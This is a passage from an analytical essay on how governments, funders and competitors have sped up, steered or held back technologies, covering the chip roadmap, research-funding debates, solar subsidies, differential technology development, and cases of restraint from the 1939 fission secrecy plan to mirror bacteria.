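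The dates support him, since the Navy made its biggest cut to the schedule in late 1957, after Sputnik and before PERT existed. It saved the time by accepting a missile with a shorter range and by adding a missile compartment to an attack submarine already under construction. Unlike the managers Marshall and Meckling studied, the Navy gave up some performance to save time.

PERT's defenders can reply that a good reputation also helps a project finish on time. Sapolsky himself thought that PERT had protected the programme's money and independence, and a project that outsiders leave alone loses less time to reviews and redesigns. But this benefit comes from looking well planned, so a rival programme could get it by copying the charts.

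PERT also has a technical fault that makes its dates too early. Suppose two independent chains of tasks must both finish before a launch, and each has an even chance of being ready by June. The chance that both are ready by then is 25%, but a planner who looks at either chain alone will expect a launch in June. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Charles Ryavec analysed this bias at RAND in the early 1960s.

### A timetable for the chip industry

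The makers of computer chips kept roughly to a shared timetable for decades, even though nobody manages a whole industry. It began in 1965, when Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to the familiar doubling every two years.

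In the early 1990s the industry turned the forecast into a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American manufacturers' trade body, brought together experts from companies, universities and government to write the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Each edition looked about 15 years ahead. It gave a year for each new generation of chips and listed what manufacturers would need by then, such as finer printing equipment and purer materials. Red cells in its tables marked the needs that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that researchers could see where the timetable was most likely to fail.

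Competitors had good reason to share this information. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, and suppliers have to start work on them years in advance. Suppose three chip makers all need a new machine to advance, and a supplier must spend $500 million on it and will earn $250 million from each chip maker that buys it. If the supplier expects all three to want the machine in two years, it builds it, and any chip maker that waits will fall behind the others. If the supplier expects them to wait three years, it waits as well, and none of them can advance sooner.

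Either timetable would be met if everyone expected it. If *f*(*x*) is the outcome when forecast *x* is published, then *f*(*x*) = *x* has more than one solution. The roadmap helped the companies settle on the same timetable. In the 1990s, Moore called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep to the curve would fall behind.

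In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued more generally that the paths technologies follow, which engineers and economists often describe as natural, persist partly because people believe in them. Companies invest in the improvements they expect and neglect the alternatives, which then look worse because nobody has developed them.

The roadmap's record suggests that belief was only part of the explanation. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001. The 1997 edition moved them to 1999, and manufacturers delivered them that year. If companies had only been following the timetable, they would not have beaten it by two years. They seem to have expected their rivals to keep to it, and tried to go faster.

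Shared expectations also could not overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. Speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, though the whole industry had read the forecast. A shared target seems to work when the main obstacle is getting companies to invest at the same time and somebody can find a technical solution.

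### The rising cost of keeping pace

The timetable also needed more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year. They also found falling productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

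One objection is that a constant number of researchers may never have been able to sustain a steady percentage improvement, because it requires a larger absolute improvement every year. Another is that rivals partly duplicate each other's work, so some of the increase in research effort could come from more intense competition rather than harder problems. Neither objection changes how much research effort it took to keep to the timetable. Anyone who extended the chip trend in 1971 was also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that research effort would grow by about 7% a year for decades.

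Fewer and fewer companies could afford to make the most advanced chips. About two dozen did so in the early 2000s, but after GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States were left. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. By then the few remaining leaders could make their own arrangements with suppliers, and the makers of phones and data centres wanted different things from their chips. The engineers' association IEEE publishes a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, but it covers a much wider range of goals and does not set a single pace for the industry.

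The pace has slowed too. Intel planned to start making its 10-nanometre chips in 2016 but did not produce them in large numbers until 2019. TSMC took about two and a half years to go from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one, and another three years to reach 2 nanometres at the end of 2025. The nanometre names no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip. By TSMC's figures, the 2-nanometre process fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip than the process before it.

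## Can funders and governments choose the direction of research?

The chip makers' roadmap worked partly because the companies that followed it already wanted the same thing. A funder or government that wants to change the direction of research has to get researchers to work on problems they would not have chosen. Scientists argued about whether this was possible or wise decades before economists began to measure it.

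### Bernal's case for planning

The best-known advocate of planned science was John Desmond Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and communist who worked in Britain. In his essay *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, war and most disease continued only because political and economic systems were out of date. He thought serious, well-funded research would probably overcome other evils, such as the remaining diseases and unpleasant work. He published a long book with the same title in 1939.

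According to Tyabji's *Science or Society?* (1999), Bernal held that the people who paid for research already had aims, mainly the growth of industrial production, and that the research they funded served those aims. He therefore did not think he was imposing aims on a science that had none. On this view, some direction is unavoidable, and the choice is who provides it.

He also thought the existing system worked badly, for reasons that Kerr (1939) listed in a review of the book. Universities did not coordinate their research. Industry funded the physical sciences, where it expected a return, and underfunded biology and sociology. Grants were too brief for long-term work, and young scientists advanced by publishing a lot rather than well. A passage quoted in Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025) describes a branch of research getting help because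 somebody knew the prime minister.

The planners wanted people who understood both science and society's needs to pick priority areas, while keeping a balance between basic and applied research. They did not want to give scientists daily orders and, according to Times Higher Education, accepted that nobody could run science like the civil service. Bernal agreed that discoveries were unpredictable, but he argued that partial knowledge was still possible.

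Bernal's main example was the Soviet Union, which he considered the one state where science was fulfilling its proper function (Pielke 2014, *In Retrospect*). But the Soviet government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and suppressed the scientists who disagreed with him. Bernal stayed loyal to both the government and Lysenko, and his reputation suffered for it.

### Polanyi's reply

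The chemist Michael Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and disliked what he saw of its planned research. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared science to a jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. The helpers do better working in sight of one another, because each can see what the others have just added and look for the next piece that it makes possible. An organiser directing them would reduce the group's ability to that of one person. Scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's results, and Polanyi thought central direction would bring progress almost to a standstill.

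Polanyi still wanted funders to make choices, provided that they followed scientific opinion. Nobody understands more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring fields. He argued that these overlapping judgements create common standards across all of science, which funders can use to move money from exhausted fields to promising ones. Manchester had given its chair of physics in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, choosing each of them as an outstanding physicist rather than for their subject.

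Polanyi also argued that nobody can aim at practical benefits that nobody can foresee. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later the first atomic bombs released energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not have had this in mind forty years earlier, when physicists had yet to make a dozen other discoveries that the bomb required.

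Polanyi also cited a British attempt at coordination. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. The Society's committees produced lists that Polanyi, who had helped write one, found vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, but the universities seem to have taken little notice. Polanyi treated this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do by themselves. But the Society was only giving advice, so the episode is weak evidence of what a funder with a large budget can do.

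### Where the two arguments leave room for steering

Fehér points out in *Science and Liberalism* that Polanyi's jigsaw comparison shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary. To show that it is harmful, Polanyi compared science to a living organism. His case also needs a sharp line between pure and applied science, which he illustrated but did not prove. He accepted that society could direct applied work. The candle, the gas lamp and the electric bulb share almost no principles, but inventors developed all of them to meet the same demand for light.

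The atomic bomb is therefore evidence for both sides. Nobody could have steered Einstein towards it in 1905, but by the time of the BBC programme the American government had spent years directing thousands of scientists to work on it. Polanyi allowed for this, saying that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle analogy also ignores competition, because the people solving the puzzle don't mind who places each piece. Researchers want credit, and in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model this draws too many of them to the most attractive problem. A funder could in principle distribute them better, but it would need to know which problems were overcrowded, and Polanyi would doubt that it could know this.

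Fehér also notes that Polanyi explicitly opposed deliberate central direction by the state, not the diffuse influence of economic or military needs. A fuel tax or a guaranteed price for solar electricity lets researchers choose their own problems and changes only what a solution is worth. Polanyi's argument hardly applies to this kind of steering, which is the kind economists have studied most.

Bernal's goal of planning research around useful results has outlived his politics. Pielke observes that Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator, demanded much the same of American research in 2011. In *J D Bernal*, a sympathetic account, Sheehan (2006) admits that Bernal underestimated how thoroughly capitalism would absorb science. Industry and science joined forces, but not in a way he would have approved of.

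### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a government with complete power over research would have to decide which technologies to encourage and which to hold back. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, explained why this is hard. While a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have planned around fewer cars in 1900, but few people then could have predicted the traffic jams, suburbs and smog that cars would bring.

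Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to assume they will be wrong, and to prefer technologies that let them discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. A country unsure about its future electricity demand could build several small power stations that take two years each, instead of one huge station that takes ten. If demand falls short, it can stop after the second. In later work he recommended moving in small steps and leaving decisions to many people, so that they could learn from trial and error.

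Critics have questioned both the dilemma and the remedy. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue that something can always be known about a new technology, because its developers have purposes that others can examine from the start. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) defend much of Collingridge's approach but think he paid too little attention to who takes part in decisions and who has power over them. Reversibility can also cost more, since small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than a large one. And trial and error works poorly where the first error could be a catastrophe, such as the escape of a dangerous virus.

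Competition makes it even harder to keep choices open. The warning about fission came before anyone had built a reactor, but each government feared that another would go ahead. A country may wait to learn more so that it can keep its options open, but a rival may be closing them in the meantime.

### Steering through prices

Economists call the influence of profits on the direction of research "directed technical change". Daron Acemoglu developed the modern theory around 2000, and Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied it to clean and dirty technologies. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

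1. A company can try to improve either of two technologies, and picks the one where an improvement will earn more.
2. An improvement earns more in a bigger market, because the company can sell it to more users.
3. It also earns more if the technology's product is scarce and expensive, which draws research towards whatever is lagging behind.
4. Researchers build on what they already know, so an advanced technology is easier to push further.
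5. If buyers can easily switch between the two products, market size and existing knowledge outweigh scarcity. Research then flows to the technology that is already ahead, and the gap widens.
6. A tax on one technology or a research subsidy for the other can reverse the flow. Once the lagging technology has caught up, research continues there without help.

An invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose a clean technology is half as productive as a dirty one, and the profit from research on each is proportional to its productivity. Whichever one researchers work on improves by 5% a year. Without a subsidy, they all choose the dirty technology. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from clean research makes them switch, and the clean technology catches up in about 14 years. If the government waits ten years before acting, the dirty technology will be 63% better than it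 was. The subsidy must then initially more than triple the profit from clean research, and catching up takes about 24 years.

Evidence from patents supports the main idea. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents for energy technologies from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks. When energy prices rose by 10%, the share of patents for these technologies eventually rose by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. This is not a large response, since doubling energy prices would by this estimate raise the share by a little over a quarter. Patenting also depended on the quality of earlier inventions, as the theory predicts, because inventors had more to build on in some fields than in others.

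Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied the car industry. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and car companies sell in different mixes of countries, so some companies faced higher fuel prices than others in the same year. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of engine they had worked on before, the self-reinforcing pattern in step 5.

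Both studies count patents, which vary enormously in value, so they are better evidence of what inventors worked on than of how much progress resulted. The car study also suggests a limit to what one government can do. A company responds to prices in all the markets where it sells, so a small country's fuel tax has little effect on a global manufacturer.

### Moving scientists to a new topic

Academic scientists do not sell their results, so a funder has to offer them grants. The NIH, the American medical research funder, lets scientists propose their own subjects but also sets aside money for particular topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls for applications on those topics to estimate how readily scientists change subject for money. He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists were less likely to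 apply the further a call was from their own subject, and more likely the more money it offered. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money is needed to offset a given distance from a scientist's subject.

Scientists required a great deal of money to change the direction of their research slightly. Their skills, equipment and reputations are worth less in a new field, and applicants may also get nothing. For someone deciding whether to spend months preparing an application, a $2 million grant with a one-in-five chance of success has an expected value of only $400,000. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

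His estimates cover established scientists over a few years. A more patient funder can pay to train students in the new subject, which avoids the cost of moving established scientists into it. It can also create new laboratories, as the United States did during the Second World War.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the lasting effects of the wartime research agency directed by Vannevar Bush, which paid companies and universities to work on military problems such as radar, electronics and medicine. After the agency closed, places that had received many of its contracts produced more patents in the same fields than other places did, and gained more high-technology companies and jobs. These effects lasted at least until the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields the agency had funded.

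The agency gave its contracts to the best laboratories it could find, and some of them would have done well anyway. Government money for military electronics also continued during the Cold War, so the wartime push did not cause all of the later growth. Even so, the persistence of that growth fits the theory that research attracts more research, and it counts against Polanyi's view that attempts to guide science have no lasting effect. However, both the money and scientists' willingness to drop their own work during the war were exceptional.

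### Does buying more of a product make it cheaper?

A government can also steer a technology by buying it, but only to the extent that experience curves reflect production lowering costs rather than lower prices raising sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to separate the two. The armed forces ordered aircraft, ships and weapons to fight the war, not because prices had fallen. Production also rose and fell much more sharply than in peacetime, which makes it easier to tell the effect of experience from a steady trend over time.

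They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that did not depend on how much each factory had made. That trend may include general improvements in wartime engineering, so some of it could be an indirect result of the war effort. Even so, a buyer could not get that half of the fall simply by ordering more of one product.

The difference matters for policy. The experience curve for solar modules implies that a tenfold increase in cumulative production cuts the price by 58%. If production caused only half of that fall on a logarithmic scale, the same increase would cut the price by about 35%. This is only an illustration, since results for bombers may not apply to solar panels.

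### What subsidies did for solar power

Solar power is the most important peacetime case of governments creating demand for a technology. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) describes how different countries advanced it in turn. American laboratories developed the early cells, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels for houses in the 1990s. From 2000, a German law guaranteed the owners of new panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. The first owners received about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Chinese companies then built enormous factories to supply the market that Germany and other countries had created.

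*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) breaks down the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 by cause. Public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period. After 2001, savings from larger factories became almost as important. Subsidies for buyers contributed to both, because a growing market gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

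Gerarden (2023), in *Demanding Innovation*, used a model of competition between solar panel makers to estimate that subsidies increased the number of panels installed worldwide between 2010 and 2015 by 49%, before counting any effect on innovation. Including the innovation that subsidies encouraged raised the estimated benefits to society by at least 22%. A subsidy in one country also led to more solar power in others, because manufacturers sold the same improved panels everywhere.

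Subsidies therefore seem to have brought cheap solar power forward by years, though nobody can say exactly how many. But the governments that paid for them could not control who benefited. German electricity customers paid for much of the early market, and several leading German panel makers later went bankrupt while Chinese competitors grew. The policy was still a success as a way to lower the world's carbon emissions, but it would have been a failure as a way for a government to gain an advantage over a rival.

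### Speeding up protection

Some researchers want to use these tools to make technology safer. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. This approach, now usually called differential technology development, does not require anyone to stop a technology forever. For example, having a vaccine five years before terrorists can make the virus would help, even if they can eventually make it.

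Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, distinguish three kinds of helpful technology:

- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people from something that others may use or release, as vaccines do.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

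The earlier hazard-rate arithmetic shows how a rival can affect such a plan. Suppose a protective technology and a dangerous one each have a 10% chance of arriving each year. Half of the dangerous technology's chance comes from a country's own laboratories and half from its rival's.

| What happens | Protective | Dangerous | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 50% |
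| The country doubles the rate of protective work | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| It also stops its own dangerous work | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| The rival then triples its own rate | 20% | 15% | 57% |

In this example, the policy still helps after the rival reacts, but most of the gain is lost, and the dangerous technology arrives sooner on average than it would have without the policy. Doubling a rate may also take much more than double the money, and Myers's results suggest the extra scientists will be expensive.

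Whether a rival reacts this way probably depends on the kind of technology. The evidence is strongest for substitutes. Solar panels became cheaper for everyone, including countries that went on subsidising coal, and buyers there could switch without their government's approval. Substitutes work when people want the benefit of a technology and not its danger, but there is no harmless substitute for a weapon that a government wants because it is destructive.

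A country also doesn't need a rival's consent to build defensive technology, but a hostile rival can study the defence and design around it. Defensive technology works better against accidents and natural threats, which do not deliberately adapt to a country's research.

It is also hard to decide which research counts as protective. Vaccine research can reveal how to make a virus more dangerous, and Azoulay and colleagues found that about half of the patents resulting from NIH grants were outside the disease area funded. A funder therefore cannot assume that the knowledge from protective research will be used only for protection. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because the best time to change the order in which two technologies are developed is before anyone knows much about either.

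Safety technologies depend most on what rivals do. One country can pay for the research and give away the results, but a safety device protects nobody from a rival's machine unless the rival installs it. A rival has little reason to refuse if the device costs nothing and doesn't slow the machine down. If the device costs money or slows the machine down, the rival gains by leaving it out, and more research money can remove that incentive only by making the device cheaper or better.

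## Have competitors ever agreed to slow or stop a technology?

Competitors have tried many times to slow a dangerous technology by holding back together. In the six attempts below, the outcome depended largely on who had to agree, what each could gain by breaking the agreement, and whether the others would notice.

### Physicists and fission

Soon after the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to keep further results from reaching Germany. He and a few other refugees wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to share their papers on chain reactions privately and delay publishing them. Authors would still send the papers to journals to record who had been first. Weart (1976) reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

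Very few laboratories could do the key experiments, so the plan needed only a few people to agree. Fermi disliked secrecy but said he would accept a majority decision. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Bohr went along with it but doubted that physicists could keep anything important from military experts.

In early April 1939 Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's request to keep fission research secret. His team in Paris feared that others would publish first, and that losing the credit would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They also had little reason to think that everyone would comply. Two days after Szilard's first letter, Fermi had written to Paris about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, and an American news service had wrongly reported that the crucial result was already out. Weart found that several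 reasons contributed to the refusal, although the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes it to a single published letter.

Any breach appeared in print, where everyone could see it and the information could not be taken back. Szilard wanted the Americans to keep their results secret even if the French published, arguing that the Americans could read the French results while the French could not read theirs. His colleagues gave up on secrecy, and the French paper of 22 April helped to start official uranium research in Germany and Britain.

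A similar plan worked a year later. In June 1940, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journal editors to send him all papers on fission before publication. He promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for reactors. German physicists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The censorship slowed a rival but not the technology, since the Americans went on to build the bomb.

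### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battleships. Britain had designed one of about 48,000 tons with 18-inch guns. None wanted to fall behind, but the cost was enormous. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that new battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. For every 5 tons of battleship that the United States and Britain each kept, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. American codebreakers had helped to settle the ratio by reading a message authorizing Japan's delegates to accept 60% of the American tonnage instead of the 70% they were demanding.

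A government that cheated could have gained command of the sea, but it would have needed a large shipyard, thousands of workers and several years. Other governments could therefore have detected an extra battleship without treaty inspectors. Smaller breaches were harder to detect, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments declared.

Under the treaty, the three largest navies started no new battleships until 1937, except for two that Britain was allowed to build. However, the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers.

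Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then built two battleships with 18-inch guns and hid their size until the end of the Second World War.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. It lost little by accepting the ban, because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative.

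A country that cheated would have a weapon its rivals had renounced, and it ran little risk of exposure because much of the equipment also has peaceful uses and the convention does not provide for inspections. A member can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom believed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof. They learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted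 in 1992 that the programme had existed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, competitors gain from cheating when rivals are slow to notice it, and Western governments took more than fifteen years to learn how much the Soviet Union was cheating.

Governments later negotiated over inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development* (not the paper of the same title by Sandbrink and colleagues), the philosopher Anders Sandberg contrasts this with the chemical weapons treaty, which has a fairly effective enforcement body. He adds that a strong taboo seems to have limited the spread of biological weapons anyway.

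### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might create something harmful by accident. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. Several of the signers worked in the field, so they were asking themselves to stop too. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. The US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976.

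Historians know of no laboratory that broke the pause. A laboratory that cheated could have gained a few months' lead, but only by publishing its results, which would have revealed the breach to the people who decided on grants and jobs. The pause also involved few laboratories, many of which depended on the same funders.

The rules that followed affected a commercial race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used material that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat part of their work on an insulin gene. A Harvard group took its experiment to a secure British laboratory to satisfy the rules. Genentech used DNA that chemists had assembled from scratch, which the rules restricted less, and in 1978 it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as the feared accidents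 did not happen.

### Editing human embryos

Editing the DNA of an embryo can change every cell of the future child, who can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls. He claimed to have edited their DNA to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

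The 2015 statement was not binding, so any laboratory or fertility clinic could ignore it. He Jiankui seems to have expected fame. A few scientists abroad knew of his plans, but most of the field learned about the twins only when reporters found out and he went public. An edited baby looks like any other, so a scientist who wanted no publicity might have gone unnoticed for years. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo and none that explicitly permitted it.

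Three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, have since reportedly considered editing embryos for pregnancies (Undark, 2026). Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, according to co-founder Cathy Tie. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, and repeated the call that November. Their members mostly treat people already born, so they would lose little from a moratorium and might lose public trust if embryo editing went wrong.

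*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting at least ten years because there is little medical need, nobody has shown that the method is safe, and important ethical questions are unresolved. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Testing would not satisfy parents who wanted to enhance a healthy child.

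The safety argument may also weaken as the technique improves. In June 2026, after a Columbia University laboratory reported progress with a newer editing method, the biologist Paul Knoepfler argued in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* that the speed of the science made a temporary moratorium necessary. A company could use the same progress to argue that the wait should end.

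### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and said that nobody should create them.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European agencies funded related research. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They estimated that doing so would take at least another ten years, and perhaps thirty.

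Since then, several American funders have said that they will not pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In 2026 the American non-governmental organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never be created (*GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued that July, bans federal funding for creating them. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in September, but there is still no binding global ban, according to The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

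Defecting seems to offer little benefit, because mirror bacteria would have hardly any use beyond the scientific achievement. If the warning is right, they would also endanger whoever made them. A government that believes the warning therefore has no reason to build them even if a rival does, which was not true of battleships. The danger comes from people who don't believe the warning. In a report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND expects that some may reject the evidence, trust their own safety measures or think they could control such bacteria as a weapon, and that there will be few reliable warning signs.

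Scientists still disagree about how early in the research restrictions should begin. Some of the research that could lead to mirror bacteria also yields mirror-image molecules useful in medicine, so a ban on creating the bacteria is much easier to agree on than limits on the earlier steps.

### Conditions that went with success

| Attempt | Who had to agree | Gain from defecting | Could others see it? | What happened |
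|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Credit and research money | Yes, but too late | Collapsed within weeks |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five governments | Command of the sea | Mostly | Held for about 14 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All governments | A weapon rivals had given up | Rarely | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field and its funders | A few months' lead | Once published | Held, then gave way to rules |
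| Embryo editing, since 2015 | Any capable laboratory or clinic | Fame, and later customers | Often only if announced | Births despite the norm; start-ups interested |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A small field, its funders and governments | Very little, if the warning is right | Few early signs | No known attempt, no binding ban |

The naval treaty and the recombinant DNA pause both involved few actors. That makes an agreement easier to reach but does not guarantee that it will hold. The physicists' 1939 plan also involved only a handful of laboratories, and one refusal ended it. Unlike the physicists, the American biologists had powerful common funders. Sandberg likewise concludes that bans tend to work when there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

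Detecting breaches mattered most when competitors had a lot to gain from the technology. The naval powers badly wanted stronger fleets, but each could count the others' ships, whereas the Soviet Union could hide laboratories. A breach also has to be detected while there is still time to respond, which was impossible in 1939 because the damage was done as soon as the work was published.

Competitors find it easier to agree to restraint when a technology's benefits are small or uncertain, but this also makes the agreement look more effective than it was. The United States stopped making biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. These cases show that countries will give up technologies they don't much want, which gives little reason to expect restraint when a technology is valuable.

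Substitutes made limits easier to accept in several cases. Parents can have embryos tested, and drug developers can use mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The navies had cruisers and carriers, which made the battleship limits tolerable but also let the arms race continue.

The two agreements that clearly held for a time were both designed to be temporary. Biologists who postponed experiments in 1974 could expect to do them later, and admirals could reassure themselves that the ten-year break would end. The permanent ban on biological weapons, by contrast, required governments to trust one another indefinitely.

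Fairness may also matter. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. It would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Japan accepted a lower naval ratio than Britain and the United States in 1922 but rejected it twelve years later.

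Six cases cannot show how much each condition contributes. The recombinant DNA pause met nearly all of the conditions at once, and two of the other cases are unfinished.

### Will everything possible eventually be built?

Bostrom (2009) suggests in *The Future of Humanity* that restraint can only delay a technology. His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

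Bostrom argues that neglecting a capability does not keep it out of reach. Researchers may arrive at it indirectly, or advances in instruments and general knowledge may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive.

The conjecture concerns what people could do, not whether they will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research elsewhere continued.

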